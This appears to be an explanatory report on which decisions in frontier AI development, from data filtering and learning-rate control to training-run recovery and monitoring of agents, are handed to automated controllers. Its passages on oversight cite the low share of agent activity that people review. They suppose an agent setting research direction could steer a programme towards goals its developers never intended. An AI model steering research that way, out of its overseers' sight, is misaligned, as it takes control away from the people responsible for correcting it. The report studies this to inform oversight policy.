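# Decisions in frontier AI development already handed to automated controllers

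## What it means to hand a development decision to an automated controller

An automated controller is software that makes a recurring decision in the development or deployment of an AI model without a person approving each instance. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, use automated controllers to choose training text, adjust training runs, score answers, search for faults, block requests and supervise AI agents. A handoff is the transfer of such a decision from people to software. Engineers have long let a formula change the settings of a training run while it is in progress. Other handoffs depend on language models good enough to do work that used to need a person's judgement. *When AI builds itself*, published by Claude developer Anthropic, reports that people drove every step of development for most of the field's history and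 that the company now delegates a growing share of it to AI systems.

### The making of a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that turn an input into an output. Training sets these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides development into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release, and notes that in practice the stages overlap and repeat.

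Developers start by collecting text, images and code from across the internet. They then clean the collection by removing duplicates, cutting harmful or private material, and balancing topics and languages. This requires deciding whether to keep each page. Training sets contain billions or trillions of examples, and a person reading one page a minute for eight hours a day would need about 5,700 years to read a billion pages, so no developer can have people make every decision.

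In pretraining the model learns from this material. With text, it predicts the next fragment of a passage, the training software measures the error, called the loss, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to reduce it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the loss as a gauge of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and requires decisions throughout. One is how large each adjustment should be. This setting, the learning rate, is a hyperparameter, meaning a setting of the training process that the model does not learn from the data. Other decisions include whether to continue, skip some data or go back to a saved copy if the loss suddenly jumps, and what should replace a machine that fails.

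Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a passage of text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training shapes its behaviour and skills. Developers may train it further on examples of good responses, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from a check that the answer is correct. Reinforcement learning requires scoring an enormous number of answers.

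Developers alternate between post-training and evaluating a model until it meets their specifications. Testers measure what the model can do and search for inputs or situations in which it behaves badly, which is called red-teaming. They have to decide where to look next and whether an output counts as a failure. The developer reports the results in a system card, along with its account of risks and safeguards.

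Release involves fewer but more consequential decisions. Someone has to approve the model for use inside the company, then for customers, and decide which safeguards to apply. Authorisation means approving a decision that is costly or hard to reverse, so it also includes approving a large training run.

Once a model is in operation, the decisions become small and numerous again. The developer places the model in a larger system with an interface, filters on inputs and outputs, and perhaps web access. Each request must be allowed, blocked or rerouted, for instance to a different model. When the model works as an agent, pursuing a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, there are also decisions about whether each action may go ahead and whether anyone should review it afterwards. Frontier developers use many such agents internally to write code and run experiments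 for the next model.

### Rules, classifiers, graders and agents

The simplest automated controller is a fixed rule. A program might discard every page shorter than fifty words, or lower the learning rate on a schedule that engineers set before the run began. Anyone who can read the code can predict what the program will do.

A classifier is a model that assigns an item to a category or gives it a score. It learns from examples that people or other models have labelled, and the system acts when the score crosses a threshold. Engineers can inspect the labels and move the threshold, but they have to run the classifier to find out how it treats an unfamiliar kind of page.

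A model grader is a language model that scores another model's output, usually by following written instructions on what counts as good. Researchers often call this technique "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Developers use it at massive scale to filter training data, train for safety and grade solutions to problems, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Because the instructions are in ordinary language, people who can't program can read and change them, but they may not be able to predict how the grader will interpret the instructions in a hard case.

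Agents have the widest latitude. An agent assigned to keep a training run healthy might read the logs, form a guess about the fault, test the guess and restart the run from an earlier copy, choosing each step based on the last. Nobody can list in advance everything it might conclude, but people can list what it is allowed to do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies keep permission lists recording the actions open to AI systems and the human approval, if any, that each action requires.

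Developers can chain these forms. For example, a classifier that takes little compute screens everything, a grader reads what the classifier flags, and a person sees some of what remains. Escalation means passing a flagged case to a person or to a more careful check.

A coding assistant does not meet the definition if an engineer reads and accepts each of its changes, no matter how much of the code it writes, because a person still approves each one. The distinction becomes less clear when engineers approve changes out of habit. An engineer who accepts two hundred changes a day without reading them has in practice handed off the decision, regardless of the company's formal procedures.

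### Choosing the rule, applying it, overriding it

A company can hand one part of a decision to an automated controller and keep the others. Someone chooses the rule, someone or something applies it to each case, and someone may be able to override the result. Saying that a company has automated a decision doesn't specify which of these powers it gave up.

When a company uses an automated filter to pick web pages for pretraining, it hands over only the application of the rule. People still choose the rule. A team writes a guide to what makes a page worth learning from, annotators rate several thousand pages by that guide, and engineers train a classifier on the ratings to give any page a score between 0 and 1. They then set a threshold of, say, 0.7. Software scores a billion pages and discards everything below the threshold, with no person involved in any individual discard. Later, the team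 samples the discarded pages and finds that the filter removed most transcripts of court hearings because their layout resembles spam. The team can exempt court websites, restore the lost pages, or add transcripts to the training examples and run the filter again.

The company can override a decision, however, only if it keeps the discarded pages and their scores, somebody looks at them, and the correction arrives in time. Once the pretraining run has finished, restoring a page means paying for more training. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it, which covers these conditions. They distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight people achieve, since cost or negligence can lead a company to leave its capacity unused.

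People can also gradually lose control over the choice of rule. If a language model rates the sample pages in place of the annotators, the standard it applies becomes part of the rule, and people set only the written guide and the threshold.

How well people can override a controller also depends on how quickly its decisions take effect. A wrongly discarded page can be restored next month, but a user whose request a safety classifier blocked has probably left by the time anyone reviews the case, and overruling an agent after it has deleted a database does not restore the database. When decisions take effect at once, overriding mostly means stopping the system or changing the rule for the next case.

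### The automation scale, AL0 to AL5

Research tasks, such as finding out why a run failed, are larger than a single decision to discard or block something. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) lists more than sixty AI research tasks in six categories and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, modelled the list on O\*NET, a database of the tasks and skills in about 1,000 American jobs that economists use to study automation. It made its own list because O\*NET's entries for computer researchers were too broad to show which parts of AI research had passed to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, labels the levels AL0 to AL5. The right-hand column below applies each level to an invented case.

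| Level | Name | Division of the work | Example: explaining a jump in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer reads the logs and finds the cause |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text, and the way of working stays the same | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI writes the plotting code; the engineer checks it and makes the diagnosis |
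| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | AI tests each suspect that the engineer names |
| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | AI investigates and proposes a fix, which the engineer approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement | AI finds the fault and restarts the run; the engineer may read about it later |

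Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. Its task categories follow the research cycle. The category for running things, for example, covers monitoring training runs, maintaining computing clusters and keeping the live service reliable. Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by stage of model development but decided against it, because work such as writing experiment code would appear at every stage and some tasks would fit none.

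The scale measures AI's part in a task, which differs slightly from whether a decision has been handed off. A learning-rate formula can run for weeks without anyone's approval, but it would rate AL0 if it contains no AI. At AL4, AI does most of the work and a person still approves the output. Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26% of its research and development work, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that a company-wide average like this can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task.

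### Execution, review and decision-making

Pistillo and colleagues, writing for policymakers in November 2026, classify the same subject by function. They use "Handoff" more broadly, to mean delegating all of a company's AI research and development to agents working inside it, a process that ends when no person remains in the loop. They divide this process into three components.

Execution means doing the work itself, including writing research code, generating and filtering pretraining data, and supplying the scores that drive reinforcement learning. Review means agents checking other agents' work. It includes judging the quality of their goals, plans and results, and watching their activity for harmful behaviour. A monitor does the watching. It is an automated system that reads what agents do and blocks or flags some of it. The Apollo group estimates that people review less than 0.01% of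 agent activity. Decision-making consists of direction-setting and authorisation. Direction-setting means choosing which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorisation means making go/no-go decisions where a mistake would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects, such as starting a costly pretraining run, deploying a model or weakening the oversight of agents.

In the Apollo group's view, risk rises sharply when an agent sets directions instead of only working towards a goal that people gave it. Such an agent could steer a whole research programme towards goals its developers never intended, and the group argues that reviewers would find this harder to spot in a high-level choice than in a narrow operational one.

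A small technical change can be a serious decision. Raising the threshold of a page filter from 0.7 to 0.75 is routine tuning, but making the same edit to a monitor so that it flags fewer agent actions weakens oversight, which calls for authorisation under the Apollo definition. In some products, people outside the developer can make such changes. Users of the classifiers that stop coding agents from taking risky actions can alter which categories the software blocks and which exceptions it allows.

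### Recall, precision and false positives

A controller that separates bad items from harmless ones can fail by letting a bad item through or by catching a harmless one. Suppose a filter processes 10,000 pages, of which 100 contain stolen personal data.

| | Filter discards | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad pages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless pages | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

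Recall is the share of bad items that the controller catches, here 90 / 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of caught items that are bad, here 90 / 288, or about 31%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the controller wrongly catches, here 198 / 9,900, or 2%.

A company could truthfully advertise this filter's 90% recall and 2% false positive rate, even though more than two thirds of the pages it discards are harmless. This happens because bad pages are rare. If only 10 of the 10,000 pages were bad, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, the filter would catch 9 bad pages and about 200 harmless ones, and precision would fall to roughly 4%. A stricter threshold would catch more of the bad pages but also discard more harmless ones.

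How much an error matters depends on the stage. Losing 2% of harmless pages hardly matters to a developer with a billion of them. A safety classifier that wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests would turn away 20,000 a day if it received a million.

Recall is the hardest of these figures to measure in live use, because nobody knows how many bad items got through. Testers can estimate it by planting items they know to be bad and counting how many the controller catches. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to test the whole chain of monitors and human reviewers this way, and cite American airport security, which projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images to measure how often screeners notice them.

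### The handoffs and the evidence for them

Outsiders learn about handoffs mostly from what companies choose to publish, because the law mostly doesn't require companies to disclose them and the details can help competitors. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could accelerate other developers. Companies also volunteer figures, each using its own measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers AI's share of research, the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power. Kaplan released Anthropic's loss curve in December 2026, after OpenAI had published its own.

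The type of decision limits what evidence anyone can gather about it. A developer can judge a page filter with an ablation experiment, in which it trains models that are identical except for the filter and compares them. But nobody can release the same model twice under different decision-makers, so the evidence on authorisation consists largely of written policies and studies of how people approve what AI proposes.

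| Decision | Who or what makes it | Stage | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to set the learning rate, and when to restart a run after a fault | Fixed rule, sometimes an agent | Pretraining | Records of training runs |
| Which pages a model learns from | Classifier | Data curation | Ablation experiments |
| How good an answer is | Model grader | Post-training, evaluation | Studies of agreement with human raters |
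| Where to look for bad behaviour | Attacking model or agent | Evaluation | Comparative tests beside human testers |
| Whether to allow, block or reroute a request | Safety classifier | Operation | Challenge tests and counts from live traffic |
| Whether an agent may act, and which activity to flag | Classifier or monitor | Operation, including use inside the company | Operating logs |
| Which experiment to run next | Agent, under varying supervision | Research across all stages | Experiments, automation ratings and outside assessment |
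| Whether to start a large training run or release a model | People, sometimes working from AI summaries | Pretraining, release | Policy documents and approval studies |

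## Records of training runs: learning rates, in-run adjustments and automatic recovery

Some of the first decisions that AI developers automated were in pretraining. Nobody could choose the size of every weight update by hand during a three-month run, so engineers write a formula or a small program to do it. The evidence about these programs comes mostly from the run's records, which show the loss at each step, the settings in use, and any interruptions and restarts.

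### Learning-rate schedules

If the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) is too high, the loss can diverge, climbing without coming back down, while a rate that is too low slows learning and wastes computing power. Large adjustments help early in the run and small ones help at the end, when the model has to settle, so a schedule sets the learning rate for every step.

Most schedules begin with a warmup, in which the learning rate rises from zero to its peak over hundreds or thousands of steps. A cosine schedule then lowers it along half a cosine wave:

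$$\eta(s) = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})(1 + \cos \pi s)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $s$ is the share of the decay completed, from 0 to 1. Meta used this schedule for Llama 3 405B, its largest open model of 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the learning rate rose to 0.00008 over 8,000 steps and was due to fall to 0.0000008 over the next 1.2 million. The formula gives these values:

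| Share of the decay completed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, in millionths | 80 | 68.4 | 40.4 | 12.4 | 0.8 |

To calculate $s$, engineers have to fix the length of the decay before the run starts. The alternative schedule of warmup, hold and decay lets them choose it later. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI used this schedule for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters (weights). *Kimi K2* (2025) reports a warmup of 500 steps to a peak learning rate of 0.0002, a hold lasting 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read), and a fall to 0.00002 over the next 5.5 trillion. If more data had arrived during the hold, Moonshot could have extended it without changing the earlier part of the run.

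Both schedules are fixed rules that take only the position in the run as input, so a doubling of the loss at step 90,000 would not change the learning rate. A reactive controller responds to a measurement from the run. The simplest one in common use is gradient clipping. The gradient is the correction that the training software calculates from the model's errors, and clipping shrinks it whenever its overall size exceeds a limit.

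Meta's staff still made other decisions about the Llama 3 run themselves. During training, they raised the share of non-English and mathematical text, added more recent web pages, and cut back data they had come to consider poor.

### Calculating settings from small runs

A person still has to choose the peak learning rate. Trying ten values on a full-size model would take ten full-size runs, so developers experiment on small models and extrapolate.

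One way to extrapolate is to fit a power law, as the developer DeepSeek did for its first large language model in 2024. It found that the best learning rate was proportional to computing power raised to the exponent −0.125, and the best batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment) to computing power raised to the exponent 0.327. With ten times the computing power, the best learning rate was therefore about 25% lower and the best batch size about twice as large.

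Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, did the same on a much larger scale at the Chinese developer StepFun. They trained 3,700 models, using nearly a million hours of GPU time (GPUs are the specialised chips that do the training). For each combination of model size and amount of data, they tried a grid of learning rates and batch sizes and noted which pair gave the lowest loss. They then fitted what they call the Step Law:

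$$\eta = 1.79\, N^{-0.713} D^{0.307} \qquad B = 0.58\, D^{0.571}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $B$ the batch size in tokens. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the law gives a peak learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of about 1.1 million tokens. Li and colleagues left this case out of the fit so they could test the law on it. They trained 120 models of that size with different settings. The law's settings gave a loss within 0.09% of the lowest, and those from DeepSeek's 2024 formula gave a loss within 0.93%. The comparison somewhat favours StepFun, because its schedule ended at a lower learning rate than the schedules behind most of the older formulas, and Li and colleagues show that this changes the best peak learning rate. They also found that the loss hardly changes close to the best settings.

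Frontier models are far outside the range of these experiments. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the Step Law gives a learning rate of about 0.00007 and a batch size of about 19 million tokens. DeepSeek used values roughly three times as high, 0.00022 and 63 million tokens. The run went well, but only a second run of the same size could show whether the Step Law's settings would have worked better or worse, and DeepSeek reports a single full-size run. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026), which proposes a newer law that treats the number of steps and the batch size separately, warns that a fitted law may not generalise to large runs.

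The other approach is to build models so that the best setting stays the same as they grow. μP, a method Yang and colleagues published in 2022, changes how engineers initialise the weights and scale the updates in each layer, so that they can tune the learning rate on a narrow model and copy it to a wide one. Li and colleagues point out that μP offers no rule for batch size and no guidance on adapting the learning rate to different data.

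A learning rate chosen in a short trial run can fail on a large model. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) describes how engineers at the US government's Argonne National Laboratory sweep through learning rates in a short run and pick one just below the point where training diverges. For an 80-billion-parameter model, every rate they picked this way failed within about a dozen steps. Foreman attributes the failures to the run's low-precision number format, which broke down at that model's width.

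Using a formula to calculate a setting hands over only a small part of the decision, because engineers see the result before the run starts and can change it. Controllers that react during the run leave engineers less time to check and change a setting.

### Balancing the experts in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In 58 of its 61 layers, a component called the router sends each token to 8 of 256 small networks, the experts. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers used to prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven load to the loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse because training then sacrifices accuracy to even out the load.

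*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out a controller that does most of the balancing instead:

1. For each token, the router gives every expert an affinity score between 0 and 1.
2. It adds each expert's bias, a separate number, to that score and selects the eight experts with the highest totals. The bias affects only the selection. The original score still determines how much each selected expert contributes to the output.
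3. At the end of each training step, the software counts how many tokens each expert received.
4. It lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underloaded one by 0.001.

With a perfectly even load, each expert would receive one token in 32. If an expert receives one in ten, its bias falls by 0.001 per step, or 0.1 after a hundred such steps, by which point the router picks other experts instead in many close cases. The model has 14,848 of these experts and the rule ran for more than 227,000 steps, so it made over three billion adjustments. People chose the rule's two settings, an adjustment size of 0.001 for the first 14.3 trillion tokens and zero for the last 500 billion, which froze the biases. They also kept a very weak penalty against imbalance within a single passage. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026),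 a survey, mentions this penalty to correct the belief that DeepSeek-V3 has none.

DeepSeek justified the rule with ablation experiments as well as the record of the run. It trained two pairs of smaller models, using the penalty for one model in each pair and the bias rule for the other. In the larger pair, where each model had 229 billion parameters, the model trained with the bias rule scored higher on a test of school mathematics (74.5 versus 70.7) and lower on a broad knowledge test (67.2 versus 68.3). It also scored higher on most of the other tests.

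The bias rule's gain seems to come from balancing over more text, which can also be done without a controller. The usual penalty enforces balance within each passage, while the bias rule enforces it over the whole batch, which leaves experts free to specialise in, say, code. When DeepSeek calculated the penalty over the whole batch too, a 1-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.253, the same as with the bias rule and slightly better than the 2.258 it reached with the usual penalty.

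### Clipping attention in Kimi K2

Moonshot's controller acts on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. An attention head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying a vector called the query by one called the key. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with Muon, an algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. Models learn more from each token with Muon than with the standard algorithm, but their attention scores sometimes grow out of control. In a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model, the scores passed 1,000, a level that usually leads to jumps in the loss and occasionally to divergence.

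Moonshot's rule, QK-Clip, runs after every update. For each head, it takes the largest attention score in the batch, $S$, which the software has already calculated. If $S$ is at most 100, nothing happens. If it is higher, the rule multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by $\sqrt{100/S}$ each. A head with a maximum of 400 has both sets of weights halved, so their product falls to a quarter and the 400 becomes 100. (K2's heads share one part of the key, so the rule leaves that part alone and applies the whole reduction to the matching part of the query.)

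During the first 70,000 steps, about 30% of the run, 12.7% of heads triggered the rule at least once. After that, every head stayed below the threshold, so the rule no longer acted. *Kimi K2* reports that the model trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss, and that nobody had to adjust the threshold.

The K2 run finished smoothly with the clipping in place. Moonshot did not train K2 twice, so the record can't show whether the run would have failed without clipping or whether a limit of 200 would have been worse. Scores did explode in the 53-billion-parameter trial, which supports the need for some control. To check whether clipping did harm, Moonshot trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one with a much stricter limit of 30, and found almost identical loss curves.

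Results elsewhere are less favourable. *Musec* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that Muon diverged on a small model at the highest learning rate tried, with or without Moonshot's clipping. Foreman, Nichols and colleagues (2026), in *Production Pre-Training at Scale*, compared five training algorithms on a 2-billion-parameter model at Argonne. Muon with clipping was one of the four that failed to keep both the loss low and the gradients under control. Neither test used Moonshot's model or settings, so the results don't contradict K2's record, but developers can't assume the method will work as well for them.

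### Population-based training

The DeepSeek and Moonshot controllers each adjust one kind of quantity in a direction that people specified. Population-based training, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, leaves much more to software. It trains many copies of a model at once, each with its own settings. At intervals, the software compares their scores, replaces the worst copies with duplicates of the best, and makes small random changes to the duplicates' settings. The schedule of settings used to train the final copy comes from this process and isn't written by a person.

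People choose the score, the permitted range of each setting and how often the copies compete, while the software chooses the settings and which models to keep. Errors are harder to undo because the software discards the other models. A learning rate that lowers the loss quickly but hurts the model later could spread through the population, and the copies that would eventually have done better would no longer exist.

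The recipes that Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot published for Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 each describe a learning-rate schedule that people wrote in advance. Developers who haven't published their recipes may do something different. Computing power is an obvious obstacle to tuning the schedule automatically across a population of models, since training ten frontier models would take ten times the chips, or ten times as long, as training one.

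### From manual restarts to automatic recovery

A large training run uses thousands of machines working in sync, so one failure can stop them all. A person or an automated system then has to find the faulty machine, replace it, load a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and restart the run.

In 2022 people did much of the work of adjusting and restarting training runs by hand. Meta trained OPT-175B on about 1,000 GPUs over two months, and Foreman reports 35 manual restarts and more than 100 replaced machines. When the loss diverged, Meta's engineers lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier checkpoint.

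The Llama 3 405B run used about 16 times as many GPUs. Over 54 days Meta recorded 466 interruptions: 47 were planned, for instance to update firmware or change the dataset, and 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* states that the run needed "significant manual intervention" only three times, that automation handled the rest, and that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. Nobody had to correct a divergence. Meta does not define "significant", so the three cases may leave out smaller jobs that engineers did by hand.

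The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training a family of open models without fully automatic recovery. The team still had to resubmit its job by hand after every error, although the cluster's scheduling software could have done some of this.

The most detailed account of automatic recovery comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, describe ByteRobust, a system that had managed the company's training jobs for over a year. It works through increasingly drastic responses:

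| What the software detects | What it does |
|---|---|
| A lost GPU or a disk fault on a known machine | Stops the job, removes the machine and restarts with a spare |
| A network fault | Waits to see whether the alert repeats, then removes the machine |
| An error that the logs trace to particular code | Restores the previous version of the code |
| A crash or an invalid loss value with no clear cause | Suspends training, tests the machines and removes any that fail |
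| No fault in any of the tests | Restarts without changes |
| Another failure after the restart | Undoes recent code changes and restarts |
| Still failing | Reruns a reduced job on overlapping groups of machines to find the one that the failing groups share |
| A job that hangs or slows down | Compares what every process is doing and removes the whole group that contains the outliers |

When ByteRobust undoes recent code changes, it overrules people. The engineers who wrote the code examine it afterwards, while training continues without it.

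On a three-month run with 9,600 GPUs, training made progress for up to 97% of the elapsed time. The system handled 175 incidents, removing machines in 143 of them and restoring older code in 12. The other 20 were changes that people had requested. Although software had taken over recovery, engineers still changed the runs often. Across ByteDance's whole training platform, people initiated 9,582 interruptions over three months, 17% of the total, mostly to improve the code or try new settings.

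ByteRobust often deliberately removes healthy machines. When a job hangs, it may discard a group of eight machines of which only one or two are faulty. ByteDance accepts this because a more careful search would leave thousands of GPUs idle. Missed faults are a bigger problem. Some chips produce wrong results without reporting any error, and the standard diagnostic tool catches only 70% of them in ByteDance's clusters. ByteRobust took 10 seconds on average to resolve a missing GPU but 71 minutes when the loss became an invalid number. Outside reviewers assessed the paper by Wan and colleagues for a leading computer systems conference, but its figures come from ByteDance's own logs.

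*Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) extends automatic recovery to reinforcement learning, where separate groups of machines generate answers and update the model. Its developers tested the system by killing all the training processes once in each tenth of the run, at a random moment. *Chameleon* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets software choose among several recovery strategies when a failure occurs, a decision engineers usually make in advance. In a test on a cluster of only 32 processors, training after recovery ran within 11% of its normal speed.

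Argonne has published the timeline of a single recovery. On a Friday evening in May 2026, a job on its Aurora supercomputer logged step 37 at 21:06, then stopped producing output without an error message. After 30 minutes, a watchdog (a program that stops a job when it makes no progress) killed it. The recovery software had no evidence about which machine was at fault, so it replaced one blindly and restarted the job four seconds after the kill. The job had reached step 296 by 21:57, when its time allocation ran out. The timeline shows that recovery can work with nobody present, but not that the software found the cause of the failure.

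### Faults that the loss curve hides

Foreman and colleagues describe a failure at the same laboratory that no restart system would have detected. The run's loss curve looked reasonable, but the model's score on a test of school science questions stayed at the level of random guessing for more than 17,000 steps. The software stored the weights in a number format that was too coarse for one group of them. Each update to those weights was about 0.00002, but the format could only represent changes of around 0.008, so every update rounded to zero. After the team switched to a finer format, a 20-billion-parameter model's score on the test rose from 27% to 44% within 800 steps.

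In another case, training was sound, but a change to shared open-source code made the software report one twelfth of the true loss. The loss curve still had a plausible shape, and the team caught the error only because it had a figure from an earlier run for comparison. Foreman and colleagues concluded that developers should test a model's abilities regularly during the run rather than rely on the loss.

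Newer monitors use measurements from inside the model to detect instability earlier. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two. One detects a pattern that biased attention calculations leave in the weight updates, and the other tracks how a mixture-of-experts router treats individual tokens. In the paper's experiments, each monitor responded to faults in the component it tracked before the loss or other overall measures got worse. A monitor like this could trigger an automatic rollback, but the developer would first need to know how often it raises false alarms on a healthy run.

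These cases also show the limits of what outsiders can learn from published records. *Kimi K2* includes an unsmoothed loss curve, but Argonne's flawed run also had a reasonable-looking loss curve. DeepSeek and Moonshot released their models' weights, so anyone can test the finished models, but a wasteful run can still produce a good model. Outside checks of the controllers themselves have mostly been small experiments like the two on Moonshot's clipping.

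### Agents that diagnose failures

Fixed rules work best on failures that engineers have seen before. Many failures in distributed training start in one place and appear in another, and tracing them takes judgement. Liu, Wu and Thakore (2026), in *Leveraging Agents to Debug NCCL Watchdog Timeouts*, an article for Meta's engineering conference @Scale, describe how they give this work to an AI agent. GPUs have to exchange results in the same order. If one skips an exchange, the others wait for it until a watchdog aborts the job. The error message names the exchange where they got stuck, which may be well after the original mistake.

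The agent groups the GPUs by the last exchange each one reached. It might find most at number 812, a few at 811 and one that has stopped scheduling exchanges. It works backwards to the earliest point where the groups differ and reads the code that was running there. It then explains what could have made one GPU take a different path through the code, such as an early-stopping rule that only some GPUs applied, and suggests a few checks to confirm the diagnosis. People validate the cause and fix it, so this is roughly AL4 on the automation scale. Liu and colleagues say debugging such failures typically takes hours to weeks, but they don't report how often the agent is right.

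Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude examined the running jobs and changed one environment setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

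Claude chose the steps of this investigation itself, which is a larger handoff than following a recovery table. The evidence is weaker, though, because Anthropic picked the case as an illustration and estimated the time saved. Anthropic also reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks, a category that includes this incident. However, another copy of Claude judged the successes, and the figure covers many kinds of work besides failed training jobs. Agents that rewrite training code or choose experiments are a still larger handoff, and the evidence about them is of a different kind.

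Engineers can stop a run at any of these organisations. Operators decided on some of Meta's 47 planned interruptions, and ByteDance halts training immediately for an urgent bug fix. Software can also stop a run, usually to restart it. Argonne's recovery program stops retrying after two consecutive attempts fail to complete a single training step, because the cause is then probably a configuration mistake and more attempts would use up the spare machines. People decide whether to approve a large run and whether to abandon it permanently.

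## Ablation experiments: classifiers that choose the training data

Software selects a model's pretraining data before the run begins. Developers can't tell from the record of the run whether it selected well, because the record covers only the data the software kept. They therefore compare datasets in ablation experiments, usually with small models, and adopt the one that produces the best scores.

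### One page's path through a data pipeline

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes its training data along with its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the pipeline behind the institute's models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The pipeline started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept about one document in eighty.

| Step | What the software does | Web documents left |
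|---|---|---|
| Collection | Extracts the text from 104 Common Crawl snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| Rules | Removes spam, adult sites, very short or long pages, repetitive text and pages not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact duplicates | Keeps one copy of each identical text | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicates | Keeps the latest version of pages that are almost the same | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | Cuts menus, footers and other text that recurs across pages | 9.7 billion |
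| Quality and mixing | Scores every page and decides how often the model will read it | 3.15 billion |

If a web page passes the rules and other sites have copied it under their own headers, the pipeline keeps only the most recent version. One classifier then assigns the page to one of 24 topics, and another scores its quality. Within each topic, the software ranks the pages by score and splits them into 20 equal groups, which determine how often each page appears in the training data. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40% of pages never appear and the top 5% appear seven times.

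"Quality" has a narrow meaning in this pipeline. The classifier's good training examples were mostly chatbot conversations and answers from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, and its bad examples were ordinary web text. The clockmaker's explanation would probably score well, but an auction catalogue of the same clocks probably wouldn't, however accurate it was.

### Turning a language model's ratings into a filter

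A developer can also have a language model rate a sample of pages and train a small classifier to imitate the ratings. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used this method at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. They built a collection of educational web pages called FineWeb-Edu in four steps:

1. They asked Meta's Llama 3 70B to rate 460,000 random web pages for educational value, from 0 to 5. The prompt told it to focus on primary and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages.
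2. They trained a much smaller model on 410,000 of these ratings. It turns a page into a list of numbers that represent its meaning, then calculates a score from them with a linear formula.
3. They ran the small model over FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of web text that had already passed through rules and deduplication. This took 6,000 GPU hours.
4. They rounded each score to a whole number and discarded every page below 3.

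The last step matters a great deal. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a later dataset built from FineWeb, gives the amount of text at two thresholds:

| Minimum score | Text kept | Share of FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 trillion tokens | 100% |
| 2 | 5.4 trillion | 36% |
| 3 | 1.3 trillion | 9% |

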